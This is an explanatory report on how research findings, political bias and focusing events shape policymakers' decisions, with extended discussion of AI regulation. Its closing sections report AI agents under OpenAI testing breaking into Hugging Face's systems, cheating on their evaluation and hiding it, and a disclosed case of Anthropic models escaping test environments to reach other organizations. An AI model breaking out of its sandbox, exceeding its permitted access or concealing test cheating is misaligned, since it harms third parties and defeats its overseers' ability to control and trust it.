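The enlightenment model is hard to test because it fits almost any result. If officials cite research, its ideas have reached them. If they cite none, they may have absorbed the ideas without noticing, and if policy stays the same, the ideas may need more time. The National Research Council committee notes that researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and that officials probably cannot distinguish sharply between the ways they use knowledge. The Epidemiology Monitor, a newsletter, highlighted the committee's conclusion that studies of the subject had advanced little beyond a report the council issued in 1978.

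Some observations would still count against the model. Suppose researchers randomly chose some government offices for several years of regular contact with a body of research. If those offices later defined the problem the same way as the others and considered the same options, it would be hard to argue that ideas from research gradually change how officials think. The congressional trial by Crowley and colleagues was a short version of this test. It led staff to value research more, but only for understanding issues, which fits Weiss's account. That result does not show that staff came to understand any issue differently.

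The order of events could also be evidence against this view. If new concepts usually appeared in speeches and bills before researchers took them up, politics would be shaping research more than the other way around. For DARE, researchers could compare districts whose staff knew of the evaluations with districts whose staff did not. If both groups dropped the program at the same rate, the decline in public concern about drugs would better explain why they dropped it.

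Weiss's view can still hold if policymakers often use research directly, provided they do so only for small decisions. Evidence that single studies regularly settled large, disputed decisions would do more to undermine it.

### Wrong ideas spread too

Weiss did not recommend enlightenment, though the word suggests progress. She warned that many of the ideas that become popular are "partial, oversimplified, inadequate, or wrong," and that the result may be "endarkenment." Sensational findings get more notice than careful ones, and some important work never gets noticed. Since studies of a complicated subject often reach different conclusions, advocates of almost any policy can find some research to cite.

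Slow diffusion also removes some of the usual protections against error. Officials who have held an idea for ten years without knowing where it came from cannot ask how large the study's sample was or whether anyone has repeated it, as they could if they were reading a report. They also may not hear about it if later work overturns the finding. So when an idea from research changes how a government sees a problem, the new view is not necessarily more accurate.

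### Demands for evidence as a way to delay AI rules

Weiss's tactical meaning covers officials who put off a decision because research is still under way. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for more evidence can delay AI regulation in this way. One of their examples is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

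Casper and colleagues object to treating the existing evidence as a fair sample of AI's risks. AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers and choose which failures to disclose. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others; for example, tests catch a model's openly hostile remarks about a group more easily than its subtle bias. And a technology can work well for years before a disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful launches. A government that acts only on documented harm will therefore tend to neglect risks that are hidden, hard to measure or unprecedented.

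Casper and colleagues also compare the AI debate with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries facing regulation promoted doubt about the science and said it was too early to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Its editors later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

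This history shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is one, because the warnings in all of these cases turned out to be right. Judging how often caution is a mistake would also require counting the alarms that proved false, which Casper and colleagues do not attempt. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but the argument may still be sound. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as one camp.

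Their proposal depends on distinguishing two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing information. Companies with no legal duty to document dangers have an incentive not to, since plaintiffs could use the documents against them in court.

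One comparison covers fifteen measures of this type in seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The European Union had nine of the measures fully in place and five in part. The United Kingdom had only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

### The costs of acting on thin evidence

Others reply that a rule written too early can also do harm. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 feared it would have unintended effects on American competitiveness. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. They think governments should avoid making commitments based on such guesses. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to establish how much risk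 AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before they create new rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* takes the milder position that highly committal policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

The history of DARE gives this reply some support from outside AI. Schools across the United States adopted the program before anyone had shown that it reduced drug use, and many kept it for years after evaluations found that it did not. By then it had supporters, and districts valued it for other reasons. If AI rules gain supporters in the same way, a government that acts early may find it difficult to correct its mistakes. Slowness is also a problem for governments that wait, because if officials take eight years to absorb a finding, the AI systems that researchers tested will be long out of date.

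Both sides would demand strong evidence for a ban. They disagree mainly about whether reporting duties are light enough to impose without it. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take some of the most burdensome steps. But the largest developers can afford compliance staff that a small company cannot. Many proposals use computing power or cost to decide which models to cover, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these can be poor proxies for danger.

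Critics also worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed, which is how evidence is supposed to work. However, policymakers may not use the reports. The US cities in the study by DellaVigna and colleagues had clear results from trials of their own letters, but usually did not act on them.

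## The view that officials judge evidence by their politics

Officials may also see a clear result and misjudge it because they dislike what it implies. Psychologists who study such motivated reasoning distinguish between accuracy goals (wanting the right answer, whatever it is) and directional goals (wanting to reach a particular answer). The two goals often compete, so people can believe what they like only if they have a reason that seems good enough to them.

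### How motivated reasoning works

A directional goal can affect which evidence people look for, how strictly they check it and what they remember. For example, a councillor who has campaigned for private bus services may ask an aide for cities where contractors cut costs, but not for cities where costs rose. If a critical study reaches them anyway, they may look for faults in its sample, even though they accepted a favorable study with a sample of the same size after reading only the summary. A year later, they may remember only the favorable study. The councillor can do all this without lying or knowingly ignoring the facts.

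Stricter checking is not always a bias, because an official with good grounds for an opinion should doubt a surprising study more than one that fits what they already know. The Bayesian benchmark allows for this. Researchers therefore often ask people what a set of figures shows instead of what they believe about the world, since even a well-founded opinion does not justify misreading a table. Political bias also differs from the tendency to update more on good news than on bad, which can affect officials of any party.

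In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) did not predict whether officials or the public would be more prone to motivated reasoning, because there were reasons to expect either. Officials might be less prone to it because their mistakes can harm many people and they handle complicated information at work. But politicians tend to have strong views, and one who changes position may look unreliable to voters. Political knowledge may not help either, since some studies of the public have found more motivated reasoning among people who know a lot about politics.

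### Danish councillors and performance figures

Baekgaard and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take an online survey in November 2014, and 954 responded. Danish councils run services such as schools and road maintenance, and councillors often disagree about how much of this work private companies should do. The researchers first asked the councillors for their views on this, then later showed them invented satisfaction figures for two schools, or for two road maintenance suppliers, and asked which had performed better.

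The figures were counts, so the councillors had to work out the percentages. In the schools version, 84 percent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 percent with the other. Some councillors saw the schools called "A" and "B," while others saw that one was public and the other private.

When the schools or suppliers were labeled only with letters, between 73 and 77 percent of councillors chose correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference. When councillors knew which was public and which was private, an estimated 84 to 98 percent of those whose views the figures most supported chose correctly, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views the figures most contradicted. Random guessing would be right half the time. The effect of their views was statistically significant in all of the four comparisons except the one in which a public road supplier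 did better.

Two years later, the researchers put the same questions to 1,006 Danish citizens. They found a similar bias over schools but not over roads. The overall difference between citizens and councillors was not significant, so holding office had not made the councillors noticeably more objective.

Baekgaard and colleagues found that more evidence could widen disagreement among councillors, although they had expected that enough of it would eventually force councillors to accept an unwelcome answer. The councillors saw two providers' results in rehabilitating patients with one, three or five types of injury. For every type, one provider had succeeded with about 83 percent of patients and the other with about 75 percent. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one type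 of injury to 50 points with five.

The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the correct answer found it more often, with their estimated success rate rising from 77 to 92 percent. Councillors who disliked the answer did about as well with five sets of figures as with one, so the extra evidence did not backfire. The increase in the gap was statistically significant only between one set and five, and only when the private provider was ahead.

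The additional figures also gave the councillors more arithmetic to do without making the difference between the providers any larger. Some may have given up on the sums and answered from their general opinion of private companies. Baekgaard and colleagues list this kind of information overload as one possible explanation. Even so, the result suggests that a longer report may not win over officials who resisted a short one.

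### Asking politicians to justify their answers

People who expect to defend a judgment may examine the evidence more carefully. Researchers have found that asking members of the public to justify their answers can reduce several kinds of bias. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested whether this also works on politicians. They showed Danish councillors satisfaction figures for two suppliers of elder care. They told some councillors in advance that they would have to write an argument they could use in a discussion with someone who preferred the other supplier.

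Having to justify their choice seemed to help members of the public. The gap in correct answers between people whose views the figures most supported and people whose views they most contradicted shrank from 51 to 34 percentage points, although this change fell just short of statistical significance. Among councillors, the gap widened from 35 to 54 points. An estimated 44 percent of councillors whose views the figures most contradicted answered correctly when they had to justify their choice, compared with 57 percent when they did not.

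The councillors do not seem to have thought less. In a separate experiment with 718 of them, Christensen and Moynihan hid figures about two schools in ten boxes and recorded which boxes the councillors opened. Those who had to justify their choice spent an average of 29.3 seconds with the boxes open, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. They did not open more boxes, but 72 percent of all the councillors opened all ten. They may have used the extra time to build a case for their choice.

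The requirement increased bias among councillors who had been in office for at least five years, but not among those first elected the year before. Experienced councillors also tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures supported their view, and to raise other local considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when the figures did not. This fits the idea that politicians learn on the job to defend a position, but Christensen and Moynihan did not design the study to compare new and experienced councillors, and they advise caution about this result.

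The wording of the task may also have contributed. The researchers asked the councillors what they would emphasize to persuade an opponent, which is closer to a council debate than to an inquiry. Asking them to explain the figures to an auditor might have had a different effect. The two Danish papers are also not fully independent. Both sets of researchers surveyed the same 2,445 councillors in late 2014, so many of the same people probably took part in both studies.

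### Aid professionals and the minimum wage

Civil servants are unelected and are usually required to be impartial. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested whether political views still affect how such people read data. They received answers from 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DfID), the ministry that then ran British foreign aid.

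Banuri and colleagues gave every respondent the same four numbers in a table. For a fifth of them, the numbers were counts of patients whose rashes had improved or worsened, with and without a new skin cream. For the rest, the numbers were counts of localities where the incomes of the poorest 40 percent had risen or fallen, with and without a minimum wage increase. Respondents had to compare proportions across the whole table to answer correctly, because the obvious shortcuts led to the wrong answer. They answered correctly 65 percent of the time about the skin cream but only 45 percent of the time about the minimum wage.

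The difficulty of the questions may explain part of that 20-point difference. The minimum wage question had a more complicated introduction, and it compared localities that had made their own choices rather than patients in an experiment. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how highly respondents rated each study, but that may not account for how hard the text was to follow.

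Better evidence of political bias comes from asking staff whether incomes should be more equal. When the figures linked a higher minimum wage to falling incomes among the poor, the staff who most favored equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral views. When the figures linked it to rising incomes, the staff who most favored larger income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly. These views made no significant difference to answers about the skin cream.

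These estimates imply a gap of roughly 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the scale, much smaller than the gaps in Denmark. Aid staff may be less biased than councillors, but the smaller gap may also reflect the questions asked. A question about income equality is only loosely related to the minimum wage, whereas the Danish researchers asked directly about private provision.

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps. At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered the questions alone in the morning, then again in pairs in the afternoon after a short discussion. Accuracy on the data question rose by 12 percent. But no comparison group answered a second time alone, so the improvement may have come from practice.

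A pair can also solve the problem when only one member sees the right method. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps with such problems because people can recognize the correct answer once somebody explains it. Discussion would then raise accuracy even if political views had as much influence as before.

The economists took more risks when the wording of a choice emphasized deaths instead of lives saved, and discussion did not change this. Discussion did remove their tendency to keep funding a failing project because of the money already spent, according to the World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases*, a summary of the research.

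Discussion seemed to help the DfID economists, while having to justify an answer made the Danish councillors more biased. This may be because the economists were working with a colleague toward a shared answer, while the councillors were preparing to argue with an opponent. But the difference could also arise because the economists were civil servants and the councillors were politicians, and neither experiment can separate these two explanations.

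### Which research each party cites

Outside experiments, where researchers choose the evidence, officials and their allies choose it themselves, so politics may determine which findings come up at all. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), looked for references to scientific papers in 49,345 documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology.

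Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited science an average of 196 more times in the next congressional term.

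The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers appeared in documents from both sides, about half the share Furnas and colleagues would have expected if party made no difference. For example, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each wrote a document about the minimum wage. They cited 62 papers in total, only one of which appeared in both documents.

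A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that both sides often cited the same research on taxation and health-care costs, but seldom did so on race, gender or environmental governance. Furnas told Northwestern University that the more political a topic is, the more partisan the science seems to be.

Like citations in speeches and bills, these counts do not measure belief. Many of the congressional documents are hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. A new majority on a committee may invite different witnesses, so the citations can change even if no member has changed their mind. Officials may also omit a finding they believe if it weakens their case. Both parties can cite the same paper and interpret it differently, as Furnas and Wang acknowledge.

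Another difficulty is that a reader could accept all 62 papers in the minimum wage example and still have to decide which effects matter more. The Urban Institute cited research on how gains and losses are distributed, while the Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on jobs. The supply of research may also be uneven. Furnas and colleagues note that most scientists among US voters are Democrats, who may be more likely to study issues that interest politicians on the left.

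To measure attitudes more directly, Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and political journalists. Among them, 96 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Distrust may therefore explain some of the difference in citations. This distrust is not necessarily motivated reasoning, because a Republican aide who believes that scientists' politics affect their results can consistently give those results less weight, whether or not the belief is correct.

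The citation data are better evidence of which studies officials are likely to see than of how they judge them. Officials who read mainly their own party's reports will see different studies from their opponents, even if they judge each one fairly. This selection may happen before anything reaches the official. In the Spanish trial by Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues, local decision-makers were no more likely to look at advice from a sender who shared their ideology.

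### Officials who accepted unwelcome findings

In Lee's survey experiment, unwelcome findings often changed policymakers' judgments, which would not happen if they judged evidence only by their politics. The sample of 690 US policymakers included local officials, state legislators and legislative staff. Lee told randomly chosen respondents that university experts had concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing. The needle exchange finding suited Democrats, who were more likely to support such programs, and the rent control finding suited Republicans, who were more likely to oppose the policy.

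Respondents who read a finding were closer to the experts' position than those who did not. The difference was about a quarter to half a point on a seven-point scale of policy support, and was statistically significant for genetically modified foods and rent control but not for needle exchanges. Lee found no significant difference between the parties in how far their average positions moved.

Lee then showed the finding to the comparison group and asked for their views again. This time the average change was significant on all three issues. Officials whose original position conflicted with the finding changed their views about as much as those who had been neutral, or slightly more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply dismiss evidence against their opinions.

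Democrats and Republicans in the comparison group differed by nearly two points on both needle exchanges and rent control, several times the effect of reading a finding. Evidence can therefore move officials of both parties in the same direction without bringing the parties much closer.

Lee's online appendix gives reasons not to rule out political bias. One is a ceiling effect, in which people who already give the highest possible answer cannot move further. When asked what share of experts thought that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, 42 percent of Democrats in the comparison group chose the highest option, compared with 19 percent of Republicans. Democrats might therefore have accepted the finding more readily than Republicans without showing a larger average change.

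The result for rent control also changes if one counts the officials who took the experts' side instead of measuring how far the average moved. Among Republicans, 49 percent opposed rent control without the finding and 70 percent opposed it with the finding. Among Democrats, opposition was 13 percent without it and 18 percent with it. The difference between the parties is statistically significant, though Lee found no such difference for the other two issues. Lee concludes from the experiment that officials want to be accurate, but does not rule out a partisan motive as well.

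To measure belief, Lee asked officials what share of the relevant experts agreed with each claim, not whether the claim was true. An official could learn that most economists doubt rent control and still think the economists are wrong, so the changes in policy preference are better evidence of persuasion.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published code and got nearly identical results. This checks the calculations but not whether other officials would respond the same way. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, researchers describe their newer experiment on that question, with 232 elected local officials. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, both for policies that conservatives favor and for those that liberals favor. Conservatives were less convinced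 by strong evidence for cash assistance, but ideology made little difference to how officials rated the evidence on two crime policies.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| Feature | Danish councillors | Aid staff | US officials in Lee's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Private provision of public services | Minimum wage | Needle exchanges, genetically modified foods, rent control |
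| Evidence | Counts that required arithmetic | Counts that required arithmetic | One sentence stating experts' conclusion |
| Stakes | None, and the figures were openly invented | None | None, but the findings were real |
| Outcome | Whether they read the figures correctly | Whether they read the figures correctly | Estimated expert agreement, and support for the policy |

The most important difference between these studies is probably the form of the evidence. The Danish councillors and the aid staff had to calculate the one correct answer from figures that could suggest a different one at a glance, and they could stop as soon as the numbers seemed to support the answer they wanted. Lee's respondents had nothing to calculate. The same official might therefore misread unwelcome evidence in a table but accept it when it is stated in a sentence.

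The researchers also measured different things. The Danish researchers tested whether people who disliked an answer were worse at finding it than people who liked it. Lee tested whether officials moved toward an answer they disliked. The rent control results suggest that both can happen at once, since Democrats moved toward the economists' position but few changed sides.

The order of the questions may have influenced both results. Lee asked officials how important expert evidence would be to their decision before presenting a finding, so those who called it important may have felt they should follow it. The Danish researchers asked councillors about private provision before showing them any figures. This may have brought the councillors' political views to mind, even though the researchers asked unrelated questions in between.

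The topic seems to explain less of the bias. Lee's respondents split sharply by party on rent control, yet Democrats still moved somewhat toward the finding. Danish councillors misread figures even about road maintenance, which is not especially political. But none of the experiments covered race or gender, where Furnas and Wang found little shared research. Bias could be stronger on those issues, and perhaps on AI if legislators come to split over it by party.

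None of these surveys involved real stakes, which could reduce bias or increase it. A councillor who will have to answer for a failed contract has a reason to do the arithmetic, but one who needs the party's support for reelection may have a reason to avoid it.

One large experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would randomly vary whether officials saw the evidence as a table or a one-sentence conclusion, whether university experts endorsed it, and whether it favored the left or the right. They would include both divisive and uncontroversial topics. They would ask officials for probabilities before and after showing them the evidence, compare any change with the Bayesian benchmark, and separately test whether the officials had understood the evidence. To give the answers real consequences, researchers could tell some officials that their council would see their answers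 before deciding on a contract.

If officials misread unwelcome evidence in tables but gave it the weight it deserved when it was written in sentences, the form of the evidence would explain most of the conflict, and stating the conclusion plainly would be a partial remedy. If they also gave it too little weight in sentences, Lee's respondents may have been biased in a way the survey could not detect. An experiment to test this would probably need several thousand participants, because it would divide them into many small groups. Denmark has too few councillors for that, but the United States has tens of thousands of local and state officials.

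## The view that events move officials more than findings do

The experiments on political bias tested how officials judge evidence already in front of them. According to the view that events matter more than findings, officials seldom look at evidence until a focusing event, such as an accident or a scandal, draws their attention to a problem.

### How problems, solutions and politics meet

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of this process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on US health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something the government should deal with, perhaps because a statistic has worsened or a disaster has happened. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities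 and interest groups develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

A proposal has its best chance when the three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so advocates keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes up. Suppose specialists worked out a plan for barriers at rail crossings, and a transport department has had it for five years. A new minister takes office, a train hits a bus a month later, and the plan becomes law by spring. The crash explains the timing, but the content of the plan came from the specialists' earlier work.

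In this account, findings can show that a problem is getting worse and help specialists decide which proposals would work. A finding may therefore be necessary for a policy without being what prompted officials to adopt it. Kingdon also thought that a crisis seldom moved officials unless it confirmed an existing worry or followed similar events.

Thomas Birkland, who studied the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined a focusing event more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997). It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group of people. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time, whereas a research report usually reaches specialists first. Officials therefore cannot deal with the event quietly before anyone else demands a response.

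### Legislatures before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, on November 30, 2022. The release only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but it was not a disaster, and the harms that people feared from it were spread across society. ChatGPT was technical evidence as well as an event, because legislators could type in a question and see for themselves that an AI system could answer fluently.

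Legislative activity on AI rose sharply afterward. In the table below, the figures for committee reports come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and those for hearings from the *AI Index Report 2026*, both annual reports by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The figures for bills come from earlier counts cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

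| Measure | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 in 2022 | 181 in 2023 |
| Mentions of AI in congressional committee reports | About 74 in 2021–22 | 136 in 2023–24 |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023 |
| AI bills introduced in state legislatures | About 35 in 2022 | 191 in 2023 |

The figures of 74 and 35 are calculated from the percentage increases given in the sources. Activity also stayed high. Stanford HAI counted 221 federal bills in 2024, and 102 witnesses still appeared at hearings in 2025. Across 75 countries and territories, AI came up in 1,557 legislative sessions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024.

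Trackers define AI bills differently, so only counts from the same tracker can show a trend. Stanford HAI even revised its own count of federal bills for 2023 from 181 to 171 in a later edition. For state bills in 2025, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 1,200, while CAID, a research group with its own tracker, found 657 "core" AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Both MultiState's and the National Conference's counts were higher than in 2023, when MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills and the National Conference counted 86.

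### Attention, belief and law

Bills, hearings and mentions mostly measure attention. Hatz and colleagues come closer to measuring belief, because they asked local elected officials in the United States the same questions in spring 2022 and spring 2023, with just over 500 respondents each time. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent, and it rose more among Republicans (43 to 68 percent) than among Democrats (75 to 84 percent). Yet 52 percent of respondents felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, so many officials seem to have become more worried without feeling they understood the subject.

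Far fewer laws followed. Hatz and colleagues report that 14 of the 191 state bills from 2023 became law. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, and Congress passed four. Across the 114 countries that Stanford HAI examined, legislatures passed more AI laws in 2022 than in either of the next two years, although ChatGPT came out only near the end of 2022.

Laws take time, and US states eventually passed many more that dealt with AI. Stanford HAI's count rose from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. But it includes any law that contains the words "artificial intelligence." One 2024 law is a $1.26 billion Massachusetts spending act for information technology, of which $25 million was for AI. The rising count therefore does not show that legislators were restricting AI because they thought it dangerous.

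Policy can also change after an election, without any new finding or disaster. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on safe AI that included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. Donald Trump's administration revoked it in early 2025.

### Other explanations for the rise

Legislators were already paying more attention to AI before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the 2019–2020 Congress mentioned AI more than three times as often as the previous one. Members of the 2019–2020 Congress introduced 173 pieces of legislation that at least touched on AI, or about 87 a year, close to the 88 bills counted for 2022. Different organizations made the two counts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of bills had leveled off.

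The hearings make a continuing trend look even less likely as the main explanation. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, or about 29 percent a year. At that rate there would have been about 23 witnesses in 2023, but there were 131.

The legislative calendar probably exaggerates the jump in bills. A new Congress began in January 2023, and members tend to introduce more bills in the first year of a Congress than in the second. Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Comparing 2023 with 2021 would be fairer. But the calendar cannot explain the whole increase, because both federal and state bills increased again in 2024.

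Expert warnings are another possible cause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of these warnings from that of a product released a few months earlier. The survey of local officials cannot either, because its second round began after the letter. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences in the period.

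News coverage also grew. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the outlets it covers published an average of 132 articles a month about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month afterward. Companies lobbied too. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met privately with lawmakers and showed them ChatGPT writing a floor speech, according to Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) cites an anonymous source who said that people in Washington deferred to Altman. Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025.

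The release of ChatGPT partly caused the warnings, the news stories and the lobbying, so they are part of its total effect on legislators. But a demonstration planned for officials may have a much smaller effect if it brings no surge of news coverage and no visits from chief executives.

### What a sound before-and-after comparison would need

The usual method for judging the effect of a dated event is an interrupted time series. Researchers collect a count for many months before and after the event, and fit a model such as:

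count = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (0 before the event, 1 after it) + d × (months since the event)

Here a is the starting level, b is the pre-existing trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend afterward. A few yearly totals are not enough to estimate these quantities, so researchers would need monthly counts over several years, using the same definition of an AI bill throughout. They should also allow for the time of year and the stage of the legislative session.

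A significant change after the chosen date is still weak evidence. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) applied the method to 175 features of writing style. Several features showed a lasting change after the release of early language models, including Gopher, which had no website where the public could use it. Gopher could hardly have changed how journalists wrote headlines. A study of legislatures should therefore repeat the analysis with dates on which nothing important happened, to see how often an "effect" appears.

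It can also be hard to tell what caused a change. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tested whether the punctuation of congressional press releases changed after ChatGPT appeared. Dash use did not jump immediately, and almost all of the increase came in 2025, after a new Congress took office. Delayed use of chatbots could explain this, but so could a change in who was writing the press releases.

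A comparison series would help with both problems. If bills about data privacy or quantum computing had increased as much as AI bills in early 2023, a general interest in technology would explain the increase better than ChatGPT would. Researchers would also have to measure beliefs and laws separately, since an event might affect attention within weeks but laws only after years, if at all.

### The breach of Hugging Face

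In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in comes closer to Birkland's definition than ChatGPT did, because it was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, and most officials learned of it when the public did.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum fine for ignoring such an order at $20 million a day.

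The bill's contents suggest that its sponsors already had a proposal before the breach, although the timing suggests that the breach caused the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it. Two days is also very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. This seems to fit Kingdon's account, in which people develop a proposal first and attach it to a problem later.

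Congress was already working on AI legislation before the breach. In April, Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill based on recommendations from 2024, according to Axios's *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of a broad AI bill that became the FRONTIER Act. AI companies were also pressing Congress that month for a federal law to deal with the growing number of state rules, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

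Some later steps seem more closely tied to the breach. Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, from different parties, proposed security standards for AI agents in early September. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, had already begun investigating OpenAI's part in the breach.

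At the hearing, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes the breach as the hearing's main example of why lawmakers no longer consider the risk hypothetical.

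The senators disagreed on how to respond. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that slowing down would put the United States behind China. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. The breach made the problem more vivid but gave the senators no new information about how China would respond to American rules.

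In November, 26 members of the House founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to hold expert briefings and promote bills. Seven were Republicans, although the White House opposed AI regulation. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders cited the breach and a later disclosure by Anthropic that its own models had escaped from test environments and gained access to other organizations. Incidents at a second company may have made the breach harder to dismiss as a freak accident. The founders also cited polls in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue.

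### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, between the breach and the Senate hearing, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up a stake in the company. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Several current employees publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

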